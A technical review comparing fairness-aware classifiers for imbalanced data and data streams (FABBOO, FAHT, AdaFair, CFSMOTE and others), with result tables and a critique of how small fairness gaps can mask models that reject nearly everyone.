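Ntoutsi had already co-developed two methods for fair classification on streams, and the 2020 tests compared FABBOO with both. One of them, *FAHT* (Zhang and Ntoutsi, 2019), changes how a Hoeffding tree grows. Such a tree normally splits a group of cases on the feature that best separates the classes, as measured by information gain. FAHT multiplies this information gain by a fairness gain, which is how much the split reduces the statistical parity gap.

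Iosifidis, Tran and Ntoutsi (2019), in *Fairness-enhancing interventions in stream classification*, adapted "massaging", which changes the training labels. Their method handles the stream in chunks of 1,000 cases. If the model's decisions on a chunk favour one group, the method relabels some rejected members of the deprived group as accepted and the same number of accepted members of the favoured group as rejected. It chooses cases near the decision boundary. The model then trains on the altered chunk.

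Neither method deals with class imbalance, and the problem was already visible in FAHT's original test. On KDD census, FAHT cut the parity gap from 6.8 to 3.2 points with an accuracy of 94.3%, but rejecting everyone would be about 93.8% accurate. On one of its two datasets, apparently this one, FAHT also labelled fewer women positive than the ordinary tree did (1,388 instead of 1,787), so the gap narrowed only because the positive rate among men fell further.

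The 2020 FABBOO tests also measured TPRs. The table shows the results for statistical parity on KDD census and on New York police data in which felonies are the positive class. Figures are percentages or percentage points, and a negative gap favours the protected group.

| Method | KDD: balanced accuracy | KDD: TPR | KDD: gap | NYPD: balanced accuracy | NYPD: TPR | NYPD: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
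| FAHT | 62.80 | 26.45 | 2.82 | 50.15 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Massaging | 62.02 | 24.91 | 15.80 | 56.93 | 17.47 | 5.87 |
| OSBoost | 65.55 | 31.97 | 3.62 | 52.24 | 6.01 | 0.75 |
| OFIB | 67.55 | 37.59 | 0.13 | 52.32 | 6.36 | 0.05 |
| CFBB | 78.40 | 66.60 | 1.34 | 62.48 | 43.63 | −6.46 |
| FABBOO | 81.48 | 77.98 | 0.04 | 62.96 | 46.83 | 0.03 |

FAHT found only about 250 of some 66,500 felonies in the police data, so its small gap of 0.09 points is misleading. This is a real-data example of a model rejecting almost everyone, although a positive label is no benefit here.

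On KDD census, the balanced accuracies and TPRs imply that for every 1,000 people, FABBOO found about 32 more positives than FAHT but also wrongly accepted about 133 more negatives.

Massaging did surprisingly badly. On Adult census its gap was 23 points, compared with 18 for OSBoost, which ignores fairness. In its own 2019 test on the same data, massaging had cut the gap from 19 to 4 points while lowering accuracy by about one point. That test used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which relies only on the latest chunk, whereas the FABBOO tests paired massaging with an adaptive tree. The pairing may therefore explain the poor results as much as massaging's short-term handling of fairness, the explanation Iosifidis and Ntoutsi prefer.

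### Removing one part at a time

OFIB and CFBB are reduced versions of FABBOO. OFIB (online fair imbalanced boosting) keeps the cumulative threshold but drops the class weights. On the police data it was almost as fair as FABBOO but found only 6% of the felonies, compared with FABBOO's 47%. On KDD census its true positive rate was 40 percentage points lower than FABBOO's. So the threshold alone can equalize the groups, but it doesn't make the model learn the minority class.

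CFBB (chunk fair balanced boosting) keeps the class weights but measures fairness over only 1,000 cases at a time. In 2020 it found nearly as many felonies as FABBOO but overcorrected, leaving a gap of 6.5 points in favour of the protected group. On the Adult census data, it overcorrected by 5 points.

These results are weaker evidence for cumulative fairness than they seem. The papers measure CFBB by the gap since the start of the stream, which FABBOO controls and CFBB doesn't. Adult census is also not a real stream. Iosifidis and Ntoutsi averaged results over ten shuffles of the data, so the mix of people stays roughly constant within each run. If CFBB had equalized acceptance rates within each chunk, the overall rates would have been nearly equal too. The 5-point gap means that CFBB missed its short-term target, probably because its threshold reacts late and swings widely. The test doesn't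 show how a short-term method that met its target would have performed.

CFBB was an even poorer comparison in the 2021 version. It labelled 99.9% of felonies positive, but also almost all other incidents, so its balanced accuracy was only 50.05%. On Adult census, its balanced accuracy fell from 74% to 62%. The published list of changes between the versions gives no obvious reason for such a large decline.

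FABBOO also did slightly worse after the extension. Lowering the majority's weights should have raised FABBOO's TPR, but on KDD census, in the statistical parity tests, its TPR fell from 78% to 64% and its balanced accuracy from 81.5% to 79.0%. Of the seven datasets in both sets of parity tests, balanced accuracy fell on five, stayed the same on one and rose only on Loan, where other methods improved too. OSBoost's results on Adult census and the police data barely changed between the papers, so a change in the data is unlikely to explain FABBOO's drop on those two datasets. Iosifidis and colleagues do not discuss the decline.

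### FABBOO against a method built for imbalance

The 2021 tests also included C-SMOTE, which handles imbalance but ignores fairness. Like SMOTEBoost, it creates artificial minority cases, but it bases them on a window of recent minority cases, as Lammers, Vaquet and Hammer (2025) explain in *Continuous Fair SMOTE*. The table shows the results for equal opportunity, with gaps in percentage points.

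| Dataset | Negatives per positive | Balanced accuracy: C-SMOTE | OFIB | FABBOO | Gap: C-SMOTE | OFIB | FABBOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census | 3.03 | 78.3 | 74.7 | 77.7 | 13.7 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Bank | 7.57 | 80.5 | 66.6 | 80.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Compass | 1.12 | 65.2 | 64.5 | 64.6 | 20.1 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Default | 3.52 | 59.1 | 63.4 | 67.7 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| KDD census | 15.11 | 80.0 | 66.3 | 78.3 | 8.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
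| Law School | 9.18 | 76.8 | 58.2 | 73.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Loan | 1.26 | 69.2 | 68.7 | 66.8 | 5.1 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| NYPD | 3.68 | 56.2 | 52.2 | 62.0 | −16.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Synthetic | 3.13 | 67.8 | 63.7 | 68.8 | 16.2 | −7.3 | −0.1 |

FABBOO had a smaller gap than C-SMOTE on every dataset, and often a much smaller one. The two were close in predictive performance. FABBOO's balanced accuracy was 0.8 points higher on average because of large leads on Default and NYPD, but C-SMOTE led on five of the nine datasets. C-SMOTE also runs on a different kind of model, an adaptive random forest, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the way each method handles imbalance.

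The results were similar in the statistical parity tests. C-SMOTE's balanced accuracy was higher than FABBOO's by 1.9 points on Adult census and 2.5 points on Law School. But on Adult census its parity gap was 32 points, compared with 0.2 for FABBOO.

The comparison with OFIB supports the explanation based on class imbalance. The class weights added 12 to 16 points of balanced accuracy on Bank, KDD census and Law School, the three most imbalanced datasets. They added nothing on Compass, whose classes are nearly equal in size, and reduced it by 1.9 points on Loan, which is also close to balanced.

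Loan was also FABBOO's weakest result in the statistical parity tests, where it ended with a gap of 3.2 points despite a tolerance of 0.01. FAHT's gap was only 0.3 points, though its balanced accuracy was 1.3 points lower than FABBOO's. The Loan result matters because Loan is one of only three datasets in the tests with a real or simulated order in time. The other two are NYPD and the synthetic stream, into which Iosifidis and colleagues inserted five concept drifts. FABBOO's parity gap was below 0.2 points on both.

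In the 2020 paper, λ, the window size and one further setting were also chosen by trying combinations and keeping one that worked well across all the datasets. Results on those same datasets probably overstate FABBOO's performance a little, but hardly by the 40 points of TPR that separate it from OFIB on KDD census.

### Choosing the decay and the window

Iosifidis and colleagues varied λ on four synthetic streams, in which the class shares stayed fixed, rose, fell or fluctuated. When positives were a fixed 25% of the stream, the TPR was below 60% for λ under 0.4, because the class weights then vary sharply with the last few labels. Very high values hurt performance on the fluctuating stream, where the model kept correcting for an imbalance that had since reversed. Iosifidis and colleagues recommend a λ between 0.5 and 0.9.

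The lower end of this range is doubtful for rare classes. A positive's factor cannot exceed 1/(2(1 − λ)), which is 1 when λ is 0.5. At that setting, the 2020 version would never raise a positive's weight, and the 2021 version could favour positives only by shrinking the weights of negatives. For a class as rare as the one in KDD census, the formula suggests a λ above 0.9, though FABBOO would then adapt more slowly when the class shares change.

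The size of the sliding window involves a similar choice. On streams with sudden, gradual and recurring drift, windows of 500 to 10,000 cases differed little in balanced accuracy, but small windows kept decisions fairer. A large window still contains people from before the drift, whose scores are a poor basis for setting the current threshold. After a sudden drift, only the window of 500 had discarded the old cases. Under gradual drift, the windows of 1,000 and 2,000 had also discarded them, but those of 5,000 or more had not. Iosifidis and colleagues used a window of 2,000 in their main tests and caution that very small windows may hurt predictions on data more complex than their synthetic streams.

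## What do later theory and tests by others show?

Ntoutsi and Iosifidis based their case mainly on experiments. Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026) have since given part of it a theoretical basis in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*. They prove that either unequal group sizes or different base rates (the groups' shares of actual positives) in the training set can alone create an equal opportunity gap. Collecting more data with the same proportions removes neither effect.

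### How imbalance shifts the decision boundary

The proofs concern a classifier that applies one rule to both groups. It labels a person positive if most people with the same features in the training data are positive. When the data contain few positives from the protected group, negatives can outnumber them even in the region where most of these positives lie. The decision boundary then cuts through this region, and the classifier rejects many of the protected group's positives.

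Suppose 30% of the non-protected group but only 10% of the protected group are positive. One could raise the protected group's rate to 30% by adding protected positives to the training data. According to Ma and colleagues' formula, this multiplies the odds of a positive label by up to 3.9, with the largest effect where all the positives are protected. There, a person's chance of being positive would rise from 21% in the original data to 50% after the addition. A classifier trained on the original data therefore rejects people there with chances between 21% and 50%, whom a classifier trained on the enlarged data would accept.

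The first theorem puts a minimum on the resulting gap, which rises with the difference in base rates. It assumes that protected people are overrepresented among the positives just below the boundary, and that the protected group's TPR does not overtake the other group's once the base rates are equal.

The second theorem covers group size. Suppose certain features are equally common in both groups, and 60% of protected people with these features are positive, compared with 40% of other people with them. If the protected group makes up a tenth of the data, 42% of all people with these features are positive, and the classifier rejects everyone who has them. If the groups are the same size, the share is 50% and the classifier accepts them all. The minimum gap grows in proportion to how far the larger group's share of the data exceeds one half. This holds only if protected people near the boundary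 are more likely to be positive than others with the same features. That condition is harder to meet when the protected group has a lower base rate, as women do in Adult census.

A further theorem, the closest to Ntoutsi and Iosifidis's claim, shows that equalizing all four combinations of group and class narrows the gap, under similar conditions and with good enough artificial data. Part of the guaranteed improvement comes from correcting the rarity of positives, and this part grows as positives become rarer.

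Ma and colleagues also simulated two groups of 3,000 people. One always had 1,500 positives, while the number in the other fell from 1,500 to 30. The equal opportunity gap of a logistic regression grew at first but shrank under extreme imbalance, because TPRs fell in both groups. Someone who looked only at the gap would have concluded that the model was becoming fairer, which is the masking effect that Ntoutsi and Iosifidis describe. The effect appeared even though positives always made up at least a quarter of the training data.

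The simulation shows that masking can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. The theorems allow for the turning point, because the guaranteed minimum shrinks when few positives lie near the boundary, but they don't predict it. The paper's only real dataset is Compas, whose classes are too similar in size to test the effect.

### Does balancing the data help?

In a second simulation, Ma and colleagues started with a gap of 28.0 points. Equalizing all four combinations with SMOTE, the technique that SMOTEBoost uses, reduced the gap only to 21.4 points, because positives in the two groups still had different features. Their own method, ACASA, reduced it to 14.5 points. ACASA tries different amounts of artificial data for each combination and searches for the smallest gap without lowering accuracy by more than one point. On data like KDD census, however, a classifier that rejects everyone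 could also meet that accuracy limit. Ma and colleagues also tested an alternative limit based on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which reflects performance in both classes.

Correcting class imbalance without regard to groups can make a classifier less fair. In the Adult census dataset, the share of high earners is 19.45 points higher among men than among women. When Lammers and colleagues applied C-SMOTE to this dataset, the positive rates of men and women differed by 30.84 points. This gap came mostly from unequal errors, including a 22-point difference in false positive rates, rather than from accepting more people overall. If both groups had shared C-SMOTE's overall true positive rate of 80% and false positive rate of about 23%, the gap would have been only about 11 points ((0.80 − 0.23) × 19.45).

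Ntoutsi's group found that the effect of balancing on fairness depends on how it is done. Panagiotou, Roy and Ntoutsi (2024), in *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation for Class Imbalance and Fairness*, tested five synthetic data generators. On Adult census, a model trained on the real data had an equalized odds score of 0.122, where lower is fairer. Making the two classes equal in size within each group worsened the score with four of the five generators, to between 0.131 and 0.155. Adding only records of women, until their ratio of positives to negatives matched the men's, improved the score with four of the five, to 0.079 at best.

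The second strategy is the intervention in Ma and colleagues' first theorem, so its success fits their account of base rates. The first strategy also removes the difference in base rates, but it mostly failed. This may be because it needs more artificial data, which Panagiotou and colleagues warn may contain unrealistic cases.

### FABBOO against a newer stream method

Lammers and colleagues developed CFSMOTE to make C-SMOTE fairer. It sorts recent cases into four subgroups, one for each combination of group and class, and creates artificial cases for the subgroups that are too small. Before training on a case, it switches the protected attribute and discards the case if the prediction changes. The table compares CFSMOTE with FAHT and two versions of FABBOO, averaged over ten shuffles of each dataset. Figures are percentages or percentage points. The last column shows how much switching the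 protected attribute affects predictions.

| Dataset and method | Balanced accuracy | TPR | Parity gap | TPR gap | False positive rate gap | Effect of switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: CFSMOTE | 79.2 | 75.5 | 20.8 | 2.3 | 11.2 | 3.3 |
| Adult: FABBOO, equal opportunity | 78.8 | 70.5 | 18.3 | 1.8 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Adult: FABBOO, parity | 76.8 | 73.5 | 0.2 | 18.4 | 9.4 | 30.3 |
| Adult: FAHT | 70.6 | 47.6 | 17.2 | 22.0 | 7.6 | 1.3 |
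| KDD: CFSMOTE | 83.0 | 79.7 | 9.1 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| KDD: FABBOO, equal opportunity | 80.7 | 69.3 | 5.8 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| KDD: FABBOO, parity | 80.3 | 71.5 | 0.1 | 8.8 | 4.6 | 11.3 |
| KDD: FAHT | 59.5 | 19.7 | 2.4 | 8.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

CFSMOTE had the best balanced accuracy and TPR on both datasets, but the equal opportunity version of FABBOO was fairer on all three group measures. Lammers and colleagues attribute CFSMOTE's larger parity gap to its accepting more people overall, but that explains only part of the gap. Judging by the balanced accuracies and TPRs on KDD census, CFSMOTE wrongly accepted about 14% of negatives and FABBOO about 8%, yet CFSMOTE's gap in false positive rates was almost four times FABBOO's.

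On KDD census, FAHT again had a small parity gap and a very low true positive rate (TPR). In relative terms, however, women received positive labels 73.5% less often than men. FAHT also had the lowest score for switching the protected attribute, as expected of a model that rejects nearly everyone whichever value the attribute has.

Badar, Fisichella and colleagues, including Iosifidis, present another alternative to FABBOO in *Discrimination and Class Imbalance Aware Online Naïve Bayes* (2022). Their method uses naive Bayes, which estimates the probability of each class from how often each feature value occurs in it. When the cumulative parity gap becomes too large, the method shifts a small fraction of the stored counts between classes. Unlike FABBOO, it can adjust the counts in favour of either group.

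Its balanced accuracy was higher than FABBOO's on seven of eight datasets, including by 16.6 points on the New York police data. Most of that lead came from the underlying model, since naive Bayes without correction was already 14.4 points ahead. On KDD census, uncorrected naive Bayes found 77% of positives, compared with 32% for OSBoost. How much of the minority class a model misses therefore depends on the learning method as well as the data. Although it found more positives on KDD census, uncorrected naive Bayes was still unfair, with a parity gap of 14 points.

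### Should identical people get identical decisions?

If FABBOO lowers the threshold for women from 0.5 to 0.4, a woman who scores 0.45 gets a positive label, while a man with the same score does not. Lammers and colleagues object that such adjustments can treat otherwise identical people differently because of their group. On the Adult census data, they measured an effect nine times as large for the parity version of FABBOO as for CFSMOTE. The comparison is biased towards CFSMOTE because CFSMOTE drops training cases that fail almost the same test.

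The main defence of group fairness is that the records may be biased. If employers promoted women less readily, a woman and a man with the same job title may not be equally able, and treating their records alike would preserve the old disadvantage. Lammers and colleagues accept part of this argument. They write that parity measures enforce fairness "even in inherently biased datasets", and that ignoring the protected attribute often isn't enough, because other features can act as proxies for it.

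This reply is stronger for the parity version of FABBOO than for the equal opportunity version, which treats the recorded labels as correct. CFSMOTE largely preserves the disparity in the data, with a parity gap of 20.8 points on Adult census compared with 19.45 in the records. Whether that is a merit depends on whether the disparity is justified, which can't be determined from the dataset.

### AdaFair on credit data

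In *An Experimental Study on Fairness-aware Machine Learning for Credit Scoring Problems*, Giang, Doan and colleagues (2024) compared AdaFair with five other fairness methods and four ordinary classifiers on five datasets. AdaFair had the best balanced accuracy on three datasets, but on the German credit dataset it reached only 55.5%, compared with 66.0% for naive Bayes. The study is not fully independent, because its corresponding author, Tai Le Quy, co-wrote a 2022 survey with Ntoutsi and Iosifidis.

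The fifth dataset comes from a 2009 competition at the data-mining conference PAKDD, and its positive class is bad credit. Giang and colleagues call AdaFair's performance there superior because it led on six of nine measures: accuracy, at 73.5%, and five fairness measures on which it scored a perfect zero. Its balanced accuracy was exactly 50%.

These are the results of a classifier that gives everyone the same label. That label must have been "good credit", because the ratio of false negatives to false positives was undefined, meaning there were no false positives. AdaFair therefore ranked first for fairness while missing every bad credit risk. Iosifidis and Ntoutsi had designed it to avoid this fault by combining parity with high TPRs and TNRs.

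An unsuitable value of c, the weight on balanced error in AdaFair's selection rule, may explain this result. The study's description of its set-up doesn't give the value used. But the rule can produce the same result even at the recommended c = 1. The highest balanced accuracy on the PAKDD data was 52.4%, from a decision tree with an equalized odds score of 0.036. Its balanced error and equalized odds score add up to 0.476 + 0.036 = 0.512, worse than the 0.5 for giving everyone the same label.

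Every other model in the comparison also scores worse than 0.5. AdaFair makes this calculation on its own training data, so the test figures are only an illustration. They do show that the rule is weak when the features barely predict the outcome, because even a small gap between groups can then outweigh everything gained by finding some members of the minority class.

Models using LFR (learning fair representations), which re-encodes the data to hide group membership, failed in the same way. On three of the other datasets, the model with the largest number of perfect or near-perfect fairness scores used LFR and had a balanced accuracy of exactly 50%. One of these datasets, Credit approval, has classes of nearly equal size, so a useless classifier can look fair even without much class imbalance.

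### Data imbalanced in both class and group

*Fair for a few* (Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues, 2025) examined a synthetic bank dataset of one million records, of which 1.1% are fraud and 4.3% belong to people aged 50 or over. The fairness method LFR and three of four ordinary classifiers were 99% accurate but found essentially no fraud. The fourth classifier, naive Bayes, found 36% of the fraud but flagged older people three times as often as younger ones.

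LFR still found no fraud after the age groups in the training data were equalized. Equalizing fraud and non-fraud cases let it find 57% of the fraud, but only about 2% of the people it flagged were fraudsters. This supports the claim that a fairness method needs to deal with class imbalance, but it also shows that doing so can lead to many false accusations. On a credit-card dataset, LFR found any fraud in only three of ten runs, even after both classes and groups had equal shares.

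Yalcin and colleagues then searched for the best proportions for each model. A random forest flagged older and younger people at equal rates in a test set of 1,000 records. In a larger test set, the ratio of the two rates was 0.575, far outside the range of 0.8 to 1.2 that they consider acceptable. Only about 43 of the 1,000 records in the smaller set would have belonged to older people, so the equal rates may have been due to chance.

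Group imbalance can also make a fairness method ineffective. *FairSplit* (2026) describes a test on celebrity photographs in which one group made up only 5% of the training images. Adversarial debiasing, which trains a model to prevent a second model from predicting group membership, left a parity gap of 52 points, compared with 54 for ordinary training. The paper's own method reduced the gap to 18.

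### More than one protected attribute

AdaFair and FABBOO each protect one attribute at a time. *Multi-fairness under class-imbalance* (Roy, Iosifidis and Ntoutsi, 2021) extended AdaFair's approach to several attributes. Its method, MFBPP, measures the largest gap in error rates across all protected attributes and both classes. It gives a misclassified person extra weight according to the largest gap that affects them. After training, it selects an ensemble that balances this gap against overall error and the difference in error between the classes.

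The table shows the percentage of positives found in whichever protected group fared worst. FairLearn and MI-Fair are fairness methods by other researchers.

| Method | Adult census | Bank | Credit default |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairLearn | 54 | 21 | 21 |
| AdaFair | 63 | 62 | 33 |
| MI-Fair | 65 | 69 | 59 |
| MFBPP | 79 | 72 | 65 |

Roy and colleagues note that FairLearn kept its gaps small by neglecting the minority class. AdaFair found more positives but still missed two-thirds of the positives in the worst-off group on the credit data. AdaFair was at a disadvantage because it was trained to protect only one attribute. MFBPP did better, but its overall accuracy was 3 to 7 points below AdaFair's. MI-Fair, which does not target class imbalance directly, came close to MFBPP on the Bank data, so explicit class balancing may not be the only way to protect these groups.

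Researchers outside Ntoutsi's group also found that accuracy can hide such losses. In *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, Chen and Sarro (2023) tested 11 fairness methods. Protecting two attributes instead of one barely changed the loss of accuracy but roughly doubled the effect on the F1-score, which combines recall with the share of positive predictions that are correct.

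### The same few datasets

Much of this evidence comes from two datasets, Adult census and KDD census. Lammers and colleagues used only these two, and the tests of AdaFair and FABBOO included both. Because they share a prediction task and a protected attribute, success on both is weaker evidence than success on two unrelated problems.

Neither is a real data stream, but Lammers and colleagues used them because they found no suitable dataset that combined concept drift, class imbalance and large enough differences between groups.

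Only one of these later comparisons, by Lammers and colleagues, is an independent test of either algorithm, and it covers FABBOO but not AdaFair. Iosifidis co-wrote the papers by Roy and by Badar, and Giang's team included a former co-author.
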